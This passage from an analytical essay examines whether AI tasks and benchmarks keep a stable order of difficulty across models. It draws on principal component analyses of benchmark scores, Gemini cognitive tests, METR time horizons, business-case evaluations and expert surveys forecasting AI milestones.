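Even perfect correlations between benchmarks would not establish a fixed order of difficulty. High correlations show that models rank similarly on different benchmarks, but a fixed order requires that the benchmarks rank the same from easiest to hardest for every model. The invented scores below show that either can be true without the other.

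| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 35% | 4% |
| Model 3 | 60% | 55% | 4% |
| Model 4 | 70% | 75% | 6% |

X and Y have a correlation of 1, because every gain of 10 points on X comes with a gain of 20 on Y. Yet Y is harder than X for the first three models and easier for the fourth. Z is the hardest benchmark for all four models, but its correlation with X and Y is zero.

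A correlation between two benchmarks ignores their average scores and how widely those scores spread, which determine which benchmark is harder for a given model. If we know only that X and Y are perfectly correlated, we can't tell which is harder for any model, or whether the order changes from one model to another.

A strong general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models, is still useful to a forecaster. If it accounted for all of the differences, X and Y would swap order at the same level of capability for every model, and anyone who had estimated both curves could predict the swap. If other dimensions matter too, two equally capable models can have different orders of difficulty, and a forecaster would need to know more about a future model than its overall capability.

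### "Claudiness"

Researchers often look for other dimensions using principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied it to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variation, and all the benchmarks with substantial weights in it had positive ones, as a general factor requires.

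The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gave positive weight to tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work. It gave negative weight to tests of understanding video and reasoning about pictures, and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scored lowest of all.

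Burnham uses this to distinguish two explanations of the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and did not get exceptional mathematics as a by-product.

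The order of difficulty should last in the deep world, because nobody can improve one ability on its own. In the contingent world, it lasts only as long as developers keep dividing their effort in roughly the same way. A company that put most of its effort into a hard task could move that task earlier in the order, and nobody could have predicted the change from the correlations of earlier years.

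### Has the general factor weakened?

If developers have begun to specialise, the general factor should account for less of the variation among recent models. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it does. He analysed 22 models, treating each release period separately, using their scores on four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

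| Period | Models | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The 92% peak comes from a period when, in Krakauer's account, developers mostly made the same kind of model larger. The 64% comes from the period when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

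Almost nothing can be concluded from the 64%, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few for a significance test on four benchmarks. If four models took four unrelated tests with normally distributed scores, the first component would on average capture more than half of the variation by chance. The 92% is stronger evidence, since it is far above what chance would give with eight models. But eight models are too few to measure the strength of the general factor precisely, so the size of the fall is unknown.

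Krakauer's better evidence comes from an analysis that adds a fifth benchmark, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The first component's share falls from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. He considers this a real divergence between models, but he did not test whether the difference could be chance. Rising scores could also explain the fall. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach the top of a benchmark, the differences between them shrink and random noise makes up more of what remains, which can lower correlations even if no model has specialised.

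Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, and he infers that knowledge trades off against coding. Much of this negative correlation may come from the arithmetic of removing the factor. The general factor gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average score, which leaves five remainders that sum to roughly zero. Five quantities of equal variance that sum to zero have an average pairwise correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

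When he pooled the models from all periods, the first component on four benchmarks explained more than 90% of the variance throughout. Part of that share comes from later models being better at everything. With five benchmarks and 19 models, removing the trend over time lowered the share from 90% to 77%. A large general factor remains among models of similar age, and nobody can yet tell from these data whether it is shrinking.

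### Is the same question equally hard for different groups?

Correlations are an indirect way to test whether models share an order of difficulty. Exam boards have a more direct method, which they use to find questions biased against groups such as non-native speakers. They compare test-takers from two groups who have the same overall ability. If a question is harder for one group, they say it shows differential item functioning.

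*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers can't assume language models would pass such a check. Developers fine-tune models to different degrees on different data, so the same MMLU question may be a problem to solve for one model and familiar material for another. This argument gives a reason for doubt without measuring the effect, but it applies to nearly every public benchmark.

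*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Paquin and Jain also split the models at random into two halves and repeated the estimate in each, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. This shows that 500 models are enough for a precise average. It doesn't show that different kinds of model share an order of difficulty, because random halves contain the same mixture of models. Many of the models were also closely related, drawn from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

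Paquin and Jain also found that small departures from a single scale can matter in practice. They estimated each model's ability in science and mathematics separately from its ability in all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but picking the top 50 models by overall score would still miss roughly 22% of the top 50 for science and mathematics.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave the same set of about 100 models school mathematics problems and MMLU questions in different languages. After adjusting for the fact that some languages are harder overall, they found that 48.3% of the mathematics problems they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. They had set aside the most stable quarter of the questions as a reference, so the shares among all questions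 would be lower. For a question that a model would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly, the average shift changed that chance by about 22 percentage points.

Poor translations may have caused some of these shifts by changing the tasks. All the models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Still, school mathematics problems often held different places in the order in Swahili and English, even though the mathematics was the same. Discrimination, the steepness that can be used to predict when two tasks will swap places, was even less stable than difficulty. On a measure of agreement across languages that runs from 0 to 1, difficulty scored 0.53 for the mathematics problems and discrimination only 0.19.

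### What happens when people join the scale

A single scale fails more clearly when it has to cover people as well as models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. Epoch's formula allows only one ranking of benchmark scores at any given level of capability, so it can't describe both a person and a model with about the same overall capability but opposite strengths.

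An extended version of the index, which appeared in September 2026, deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It includes nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The developers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

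| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance work tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests |

With four axes, no single order of difficulty applies to every person and model. A puzzle benchmark can be easier than a science benchmark for a person but harder for a model, because the person and the model have different mixtures of abilities.

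The four-axis version was much better than a one-axis version at predicting scores that the developers had left out of the fit, with a lead of about 1,000 points, give or take 33, on their measure of accuracy. Some of that advantage probably comes from the human test-takers, whose results a single axis fits worst. The comparison is therefore good evidence that describing people and models together takes more than one scale, but weaker evidence that describing models alone does.

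The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks filled and about six scores for the average test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure found different sets of axes. The developers had to require that experts be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and to nudge the fit toward placing each new model in a family above its predecessor. The second assumption partly presupposes that new models improve at everything, which is something a forecaster would want to find out.

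Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different answer from the other six. They fitted the scores equally well and agreed on the axes, but placed the human tiers and 18 older or smaller models differently. In the six majority runs, the best models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence, but in the other four they had not. The choice between the two answers moved some forecasts of when AI would pass a human tier by months and others by years. No frontier model had been tested on the benchmarks that define the legacy axis most purely, so recent models' positions on that axis come from the assumptions rather than from results.

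### Rating tasks by what they demand

All of these methods infer difficulty from the results of whichever models were tested. The ADeLe Team objects that this can hide the abilities a forecaster cares about. An ability that every model in a generation has, or that every model lacks, explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis won't find it. An ability that no current model has could determine which tasks models master last without showing up in today's correlations.

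ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", instead starts by rating each task against fixed rubrics for 18 demands. These include attention, several kinds of reasoning, knowledge of various sciences, and volume, which reflects how long the task would take a person. The ratings form the task's profile. ADeLe then builds a profile for each model by using its successes and failures to estimate how much of each demand the model can handle. Because the rubrics are fixed, new models don't change a task's profile, but they can change its difficulty on Epoch's scale.

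The team tested the method by predicting which tasks each of 15 models would solve. They measured how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a task the model solved than to one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Across the models, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new examples of familiar kinds of task, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on new kinds of task.

These predictions are useful but far from complete, and the test included no model released after early 2025. It is still unclear whether the same 18 scales suit agents that work for days. The team says the choice of scales matters less than checking them against real results, and it has called for an updated version.

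ADeLe replaces a single order of difficulty with a partial one. If task B demands at least as much as task A on all 18 scales and more on some, B should be harder for every model, assuming the ratings capture everything that affects difficulty. If A demands more knowledge and B more reasoning, the order depends on how good the model is at each. So a forecaster could trust the order of two tasks when one is a more demanding version of the other, but less so when they are hard for different reasons.

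### What survives if the scores are only ordinal

Even if one scale described all models well, its numbers might be good only for ranking them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the scores can't support such comparisons because they show which of two models is more capable but not by how much.

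His argument depends on the shape of the curve. With a slope of 1, Epoch's formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Those distances come from the S-shaped curve the researchers chose, and other curves can fit the same scores about as well. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the scores still rank the models, but the distances between them could be almost anything. By Ho and colleagues' own estimates, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people found the earlier step more impressive. Sparse data on older models may partly explain this odd result.

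Lewis concedes that the choice among ordinary curves barely affects the overall picture. He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer models are built for. An apparent acceleration in capability could therefore be partly due to the choice of tests, though he calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

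The objection weakens claims about speed more than claims about order. If benchmark X reaches 50% at a capability of 140 and benchmark Y at 150, stretching or squeezing the scale moves both thresholds but can't put Y before X, and curves that cross will still cross. Ordinal scores are therefore enough to test whether tasks have a fixed order, but a forecaster can't assume that the next ten points will take as much progress as the last ten.

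The safest use of the index is to predict something with its own units, such as hours of work, because the prediction can then be checked. Ho and colleagues did this with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. The relationship may not stay linear for future models.

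Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may be a better way to forecast it than using the index, especially where models have different strengths. The index can then serve as a baseline. When several new models score higher on a benchmark than predicted from the index, that benchmark is becoming easier relative to the others, and a forecaster who relies on the old order of difficulty should check whether its place in that order has changed.

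## Have tasks changed places from one generation of models to the next?

Researchers can test whether tasks change places by giving the same tasks to successive models. Two tasks have swapped if an older model does clearly better on the first and a newer model does clearly better on the second. Often the easier task just improves faster, so the gap widens but the order stays the same. People call both patterns uneven progress, but only a swap contradicts a fixed order of difficulty.

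### Nine tests on six Gemini models

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave nine tests with 428 questions to six of Google's Gemini models. The models span three generations, each with a smaller Flash and a larger Pro version. The researchers based the tests on a standard adult intelligence test but added much harder questions, because early models already scored near the top of the human range on its verbal and memory parts.

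In the four memory tests, a model had to recognise a string of up to 1,600 characters, or pick out the correctly reversed or sorted version of it. In pattern completion, it had to work out the rule behind a set of shapes. In anomaly detection, the researchers removed an essential element from a picture and asked the model what was wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and lists the tests from easiest to hardest for the oldest model.

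| Test (number of questions) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (184) | 96 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Recognising digits (18) | 67 | 72 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits (18) | 61 | 72 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Anomaly detection (49) | 53 | 55 | 53 | 63 | 69 | 80 |
| Sorting digits and letters (18) | 50 | 78 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
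| Algebra in words (39) | 46 | 62 | 87 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| Reversing digits (18) | 39 | 56 | 67 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Algebra in pictures (39) | 31 | 28 | 69 | 69 | 92 | 97 |
| Pattern completion (45) | 29 | 36 | 53 | 62 | 84 | 80 |

Anomaly detection and algebra in pictures clearly swapped places. Both 1.5 models did better at anomaly detection, by 22 and 27 points, while both of the newest models did better at the algebra, by 23 and 18 points. By a rough calculation, each of these four gaps is more than two standard errors. This is the most striking of 36 possible pairs, so some of the swap's size may be luck, but the swap appears no matter which 1.5 model is compared with which of the newest models.

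Most of the other changes in rank are small or come from tests on which models reached 100%. Anomaly detection also fell behind pattern completion on 3.0 Flash, but the two were level again on 3.1 Pro. Between 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, before any model reached 100% on a test, the rank correlation of the nine tests is about .63, or about .89 without anomaly detection. Anomaly detection therefore accounts for most of the disagreement between the two rankings, and a forecaster who trusted the old order would have done fairly well on the other eight tests.

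The swap would have been hard to predict. The curves crossed because algebra in pictures has high discrimination, meaning a steep curve, while anomaly detection has low discrimination. But scores for algebra in pictures fell slightly between the two 1.5 models, so nobody could have told from them how steep its curve would be.

Models from other companies seem to have similar trouble with missing details. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also gave the original human test to six earlier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the median person on that test's version of algebra in pictures, but all six models scored at about the 0.1th percentile at spotting what was missing from a picture. They also ran the nine new tests on an OpenAI series from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 and report similarly uneven progress in visual reasoning, though two of the six models in that series can't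 process images.

The study's main statistical model can't detect a swap. It predicts the log odds of a correct answer from the model version and a constant difficulty for each test and question. As in the Rasch model, an improvement in ability then raises the odds by the same factor on every question. The fitted factor between 1.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro is 52, which is good evidence that the models improved overall. The evidence that they improved unevenly comes only from the scores on the separate tests. Between those two models, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3-fold for anomaly detection, 10-fold for pattern completion and 85-fold for algebra in pictures. The last figure is very imprecise because 3.1 Pro made only one mistake, but chance can't plausibly account for the whole spread.

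### The same algebra in words and in pictures

Both algebra tests ask about balanced scales. In an easy question, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, and the model must decide what balances one yellow triangle (one purple cross). Harder questions use up to four scales and several shapes. One test describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture. Because both use the same mathematical framework, a difference in scores should come mainly from the format.

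1.5 Flash scored 15 points higher when the questions were in words than when they were in pictures. The gap was 33 points for 1.5 Pro, 18 for 2.5 Flash and 21 for 2.5 Pro. It shrank to 3 points for 3.0 Flash and disappeared for 3.1 Pro, which answered 38 of the 39 questions correctly in each format. None of these models scored higher with pictures than with words.

The gap between pictures and language disappeared in Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' scores for the two newest models, although the first four models had given good reason to expect pictures to keep lagging. The paper calls the slower progress with pictures the most telling evidence that the models' architecture favours language, but the newest scores don't support this. If the architecture had made algebra in pictures much harder, the gap should have persisted. A gap may remain on harder questions, since both tests are now too easy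 to show one.

The researchers also suggest that scaling alone may never solve anomaly detection, which they think requires a model of how the world works. Scores on that test stayed flat from 1.5 Flash to 2.5 Flash but have risen with every model since, to 80%, so models now seem able to improve at anomaly detection, though slowly.

### Time horizons in different domains

Nine tests with a few dozen questions each can show that tasks have changed places, but not how far apart whole fields of work are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is more useful for measuring that distance. METR took nine existing benchmarks, found or estimated how long the tasks take people, and calculated models' time horizons in each domain.

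| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer on screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

A one-hour software task was much easier for AI than a one-hour task of clicking through websites and programs. AI was improving about as fast at computer use as at software, so METR described computer use as roughly two years behind. Closing a 50-fold gap takes 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at one doubling every four months.

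Equal growth in horizons preserves the order, as equal gains in ability do, but again only if the curves are equally steep. If every horizon doubles in the same time, the ratio between any two stays constant. A four-minute computer task that was harder than a one-hour software task would stay harder, though models would eventually do both.

Unequal growth changes the order only if the domain that is behind grows faster. If the leading domain grows faster, the two just draw apart. The time until a swap is

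months until swap = log₂(ratio of horizons) / (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

where d₁ is the doubling time in months of the domain that is behind and d₂ that of the leader. Suppose software has a horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every four months, and computer use has a horizon of 2 minutes. If computer use doubles every two months, it catches up in just under two years, when both horizons are about 80 hours. If it doubles every three months, catching up takes more than five and a half years. By then both horizons would be about a century of full-time work, if anyone believed that the trends could last so long.

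Small differences in growth rate can soon reverse a small gap between domains, but not a 50-fold gap within any period that matters to a forecaster. Among the domains that METR grouped with software, doubling times ranged from two to six months. If two domains start level and one doubles every three months while the other doubles every six, they will differ by a factor of four after a year. The order of broad domains is therefore probably more stable than the order within the leading group.

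METR's figures for computer use are also rough. They depend mainly on one benchmark, OSWorld, for which METR had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a better tool for clicking might close much of the gap without a better model. Fithian also found that software tasks hardly get more difficult between 2 and 30 minutes in length. If the same were true of computer use, the computer-use horizon could double several times in that range with very little gain in ability.

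*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's software results to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. Errors of that size would not erase a 50-fold gap between domains, but they might erase a twofold one.

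METR has continued to measure time horizons for software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, where they have grown much longer. In January 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update uses longer tasks and, according to Faisal, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with the frontier horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

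If the time horizon for computer use had stayed 50 times shorter than the one for software, a 40-hour software horizon would imply a computer-use horizon of about 48 minutes. This figure is an extrapolation. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Business cases

A program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, so questions that call for analysis and advice are a useful further test. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested frontier AI on 615 such questions, drawn from 238 business-school cases in eighteen disciplines, in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. One task was to value a luxury carmaker, and another was to advise on whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but uncollaborative doctor. A second AI model graded the answers against checklists based on the instructors' solutions,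 and human graders checked a sample.

Four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, scored 64%, 81%, 85% and 87% on average. All twelve disciplines with at least 15 questions improved by more than ten points. The largest gains Patel and colleagues highlight were in economics (32 points), accounting (29) and finance (29), where GPT-4 Turbo had been weak. Larger gains in weak disciplines can change the order or just narrow the gaps between scores, so the gains alone don't show which disciplines changed places.

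Disciplines ranked very similarly in difficulty for models of the same period. Patel and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview using Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. They got 0.79, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of models. They later added Claude Fable 5, a much larger model that Anthropic promoted especially for software engineering. Its overall score was almost the same as Sonnet 4.6's, and adding it did not change which disciplines were easier or harder.

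A stable order of disciplines is only weak evidence for a stable order of tasks, though. Discipline explained less than 4% of the variation in scores between questions, and nearly half of the variation was between questions about the same case, so many questions could change places without affecting the averages for marketing or finance.

### Changes that only look like swaps

A task can seem to change places because of saturation, when models get nearly everything right. Vocabulary was the easiest of the nine Gemini tests for 1.5 Flash and the fifth easiest for 3.1 Pro, but 3.1 Pro missed just one of 184 vocabulary questions. Vocabulary ranked lower only because 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on the four memory tests, which have 18 questions each. A model that was right 85% of the time would get all 18 right about one time in twenty. When scores are nearly perfect, ranks mean very little unless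 a test is very long, and researchers need harder questions of the same kind to tell which task is easier.

Leaked test items can move a task earlier in the order without any gain in the skill it is supposed to test. A milder form of this problem is that a model may have read about the subject of a question. Frontier models scored 86% on finance questions about real firms but 71% on those about fictional firms. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had read about the real companies' finances in public filings and the press. If newer models had read more about those companies, their finance scores could overtake their scores in another discipline even if they were no better at financial analysis. Fictional or freshly written questions help check for this effect. Across the whole benchmark, the OpenAI models improved by 23 points on both real and fictional cases, so familiarity with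 real firms probably explains little of the overall gain.

Changing the set of tasks can distort comparisons of growth rates. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also moved to new testing software, which had a much smaller effect. Its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If METR had changed the tasks in only one domain, that alone could have made the domain appear to gain on others by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

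The method of analysis can have a similar effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. To compare generations fairly, researchers have to run the old and new models on the same tasks and analyse all the results in the same way.

A different pass mark can reverse the order even for the same answers. When Patel and colleagues gave partial credit, marketing and sales was the hardest discipline. When they counted only answers that met every point on the checklist, operations and service management was the hardest. The pass mark also changed which questions seemed to improve most across the OpenAI models:

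| Gain from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4 | Partial credit | Complete answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical questions | 29 points | 30 points |
| Non-numerical questions | 21 points | 36 points |

Both columns are correct, but a forecaster who takes an older ranking from one and a newer ranking from the other may report that tasks changed places when they didn't.

The swap between anomaly detection and algebra in pictures passes most of these checks. The models came from the same developer and answered the same questions, scored the same way. The researchers made new questions instead of reusing public ones. Scores on anomaly detection are also well below the ceiling. The swap had already appeared on 2.5 Flash, when neither test was close to saturation, but the gap was then too small to rule out chance.

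### Will the unevenness last?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that people should expect AI to stay uneven, because developers can most easily train models on tasks whose results they can check, and because much human work depends on context that nobody has written down. Ethan Mollick also expects the unevenness to persist. In *The Shape of AI*, he points to weaknesses such as language models' inability to learn permanently from new experience, and argues that a single weakness can hold back a system that is excellent at everything else.

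The economist Joshua Gans offers a mathematical version of this view in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Gans places tasks along a line, with right answers that vary along it like a random walk. The AI knows the answers at scattered points and fills in the rest as well as possible. If two known points are a distance L apart, the expected squared error at a distance x from one of them is proportional to

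x(L − x)/L

The AI's error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. Scaling up the AI adds known points, which reduces the average error, but some gaps will always be wider than others. Doubling the number of known points halves the errors but keeps their pattern, so the AI's weak spots are as bad as before relative to its strong ones. In this setup, tasks can also change places, because a new point in the middle of a wide gap turns one of the AI's worst tasks into one of its best.

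Recent evidence from real work gives this side some support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

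Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap with OpenAI's figure grew between June and October 2026. The comparison is shaky because the benchmark figures are extrapolations and the companies' figures come from different tasks, some of which may have been impossible. If Naam is right, performance on messy work is falling further behind performance on benchmark tasks, but it was already behind, so the order of the two has not changed.

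People who expect general progress to fill the gaps, and so see weaknesses as usually temporary, can point to the strong general factor in benchmark scores and to METR's finding that no domain showed progress clearly slower than exponential. METR suggested that even where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes at a time, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. Commercial pressure also helps close the gaps, since companies have most to gain from fixing whatever is holding their products back, as Mollick himself observes.

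People who expect unevenness to last have to explain why algebra in pictures caught up with algebra in words, and why economics, accounting and finance improved so much from a weak start. They can argue that developers can close gaps on these tasks because the tasks have clear answers. That explains the gains in accounting better than it explains the 36-point rise in complete answers to non-numerical business questions.

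Those who expect the gaps to close have to explain the slow progress in anomaly detection and self-driving. They can reply that both are still improving, and that even the last tasks to be solved could be solved soon. But METR had almost no data on domains with short horizons, and said it did not know whether they would catch up or stagnate. It also warned that benchmarks may favour fields where people already expect quick progress, so its finding of exponential growth everywhere may partly reflect which fields have benchmarks.

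How the gaps between domains close matters more to a forecaster than whether they close. If AI improved equally in every domain, it would stay as uneven as it is now and the order of difficulty would not change. If developers instead fixed one weakness at a time, AI would become more even, but the order would change along the way.

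## Did forecasters get the order of milestones right?

Since 2016, surveys have asked AI researchers when AI will reach particular milestones. Their predicted dates for thirty or more tasks also imply an order, although readers usually focus on whether the dates were too early or too late. AI has now reached enough of the milestones that part of this order can be checked.

### The surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016. The survey covered 32 milestones, but each respondent saw only some, so most milestones drew 24 to 50 answers. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year, even if it chose not to.

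Some milestones had demanding wording. One required a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and another required a robot to assemble any Lego set from its instructions without specialised hardware. For mathematical research, AI had to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously", and choose which theorems to prove. Truck driving was covered by a separate question about whole occupations, which required machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people.

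The team repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents in 2023 expected only six of 39 tasks to take more than ten years. These included wiring a new house (17 years), writing a good machine-learning paper (19), proving publishable theorems (22) and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (27). The 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) adds a comparison with the 2016 answers.

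### The expected order and the actual one

Two people have graded the 2016 forecasts. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counts eleven of the 32 milestones as reached by 2023. Levermore (2023) counts ten, the same ones except for the high-school essay. The largest change since 2023 has been in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid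 flow. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

On 4 December, OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the papers extend the result to infinitely many. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, calls the conjecture the last great problem of geometric topology. One of OpenAI's two proofs uses tools that Morrison helped develop, and the Lean proof follows the other.

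The table ranks ten milestones by the dates researchers predicted in 2016. "Not by 2023" means the milestone was still unmet in 2023, though someone may have met it since.

| Expected rank | Milestone | Expected year | Reached | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Alexander |
| 2 | Fold laundry | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Alexander |
| 3 | Answer factual questions using the web | 2023 | 2022 | Alexander |
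| 4 | Transcribe speech | 2024 | 2022 | Alexander |
| 5 | Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2021 | Alexander |
| 6 | Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Alexander |
| 7 | Write a high-school essay | 2026 | 2023 | Alexander |
| 8 | Drive a truck | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Grace and colleagues, whose respondents still expected it after 2027 |
| 9 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Not by 2023 | Alexander |
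| 10 | Mathematical research | 2059 | 2026 | Williams |

Ten milestones make 45 pairs. The order of 34 pairs is clear from the dates, and the researchers predicted 27 of those correctly (79%). Four of their seven errors came from expecting AI to fold laundry before it could handle web questions, transcription, code and essays. If robots still can't fold laundry, assemble Lego or drive trucks to the survey's standard, then AI reached the mathematical research milestone before those three. The researchers expected the opposite, so their score would fall to 27 of 37 (73%).

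The choice of milestones affects these percentages, so the full list is a fairer test. Pairing each of the eleven milestones that Alexander counts as reached with each of the 21 others gives 231 pairs. The experts had given both tasks the same date in 57 of them, often a round ten years. In 115 of the remaining 174 pairs, or 66%, they correctly gave the reached milestone the earlier date, where guessing would get half right. Alexander marks two of the eleven as unmet in a later table, and counting them that way raises the figure to 73%.

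Much of that success comes from four tasks that the experts placed after 2030: deciphering a newly discovered language from one bilingual text, writing a bestseller, matching the best Putnam entrants and proving publishable theorems. AI had achieved none of them by 2023, so every pair that included one of them counted as correct. Without those four, the experts got 71 of 130 pairs right (55%), hardly better than chance. AI has now achieved one of the four, 33 years earlier than the experts predicted.

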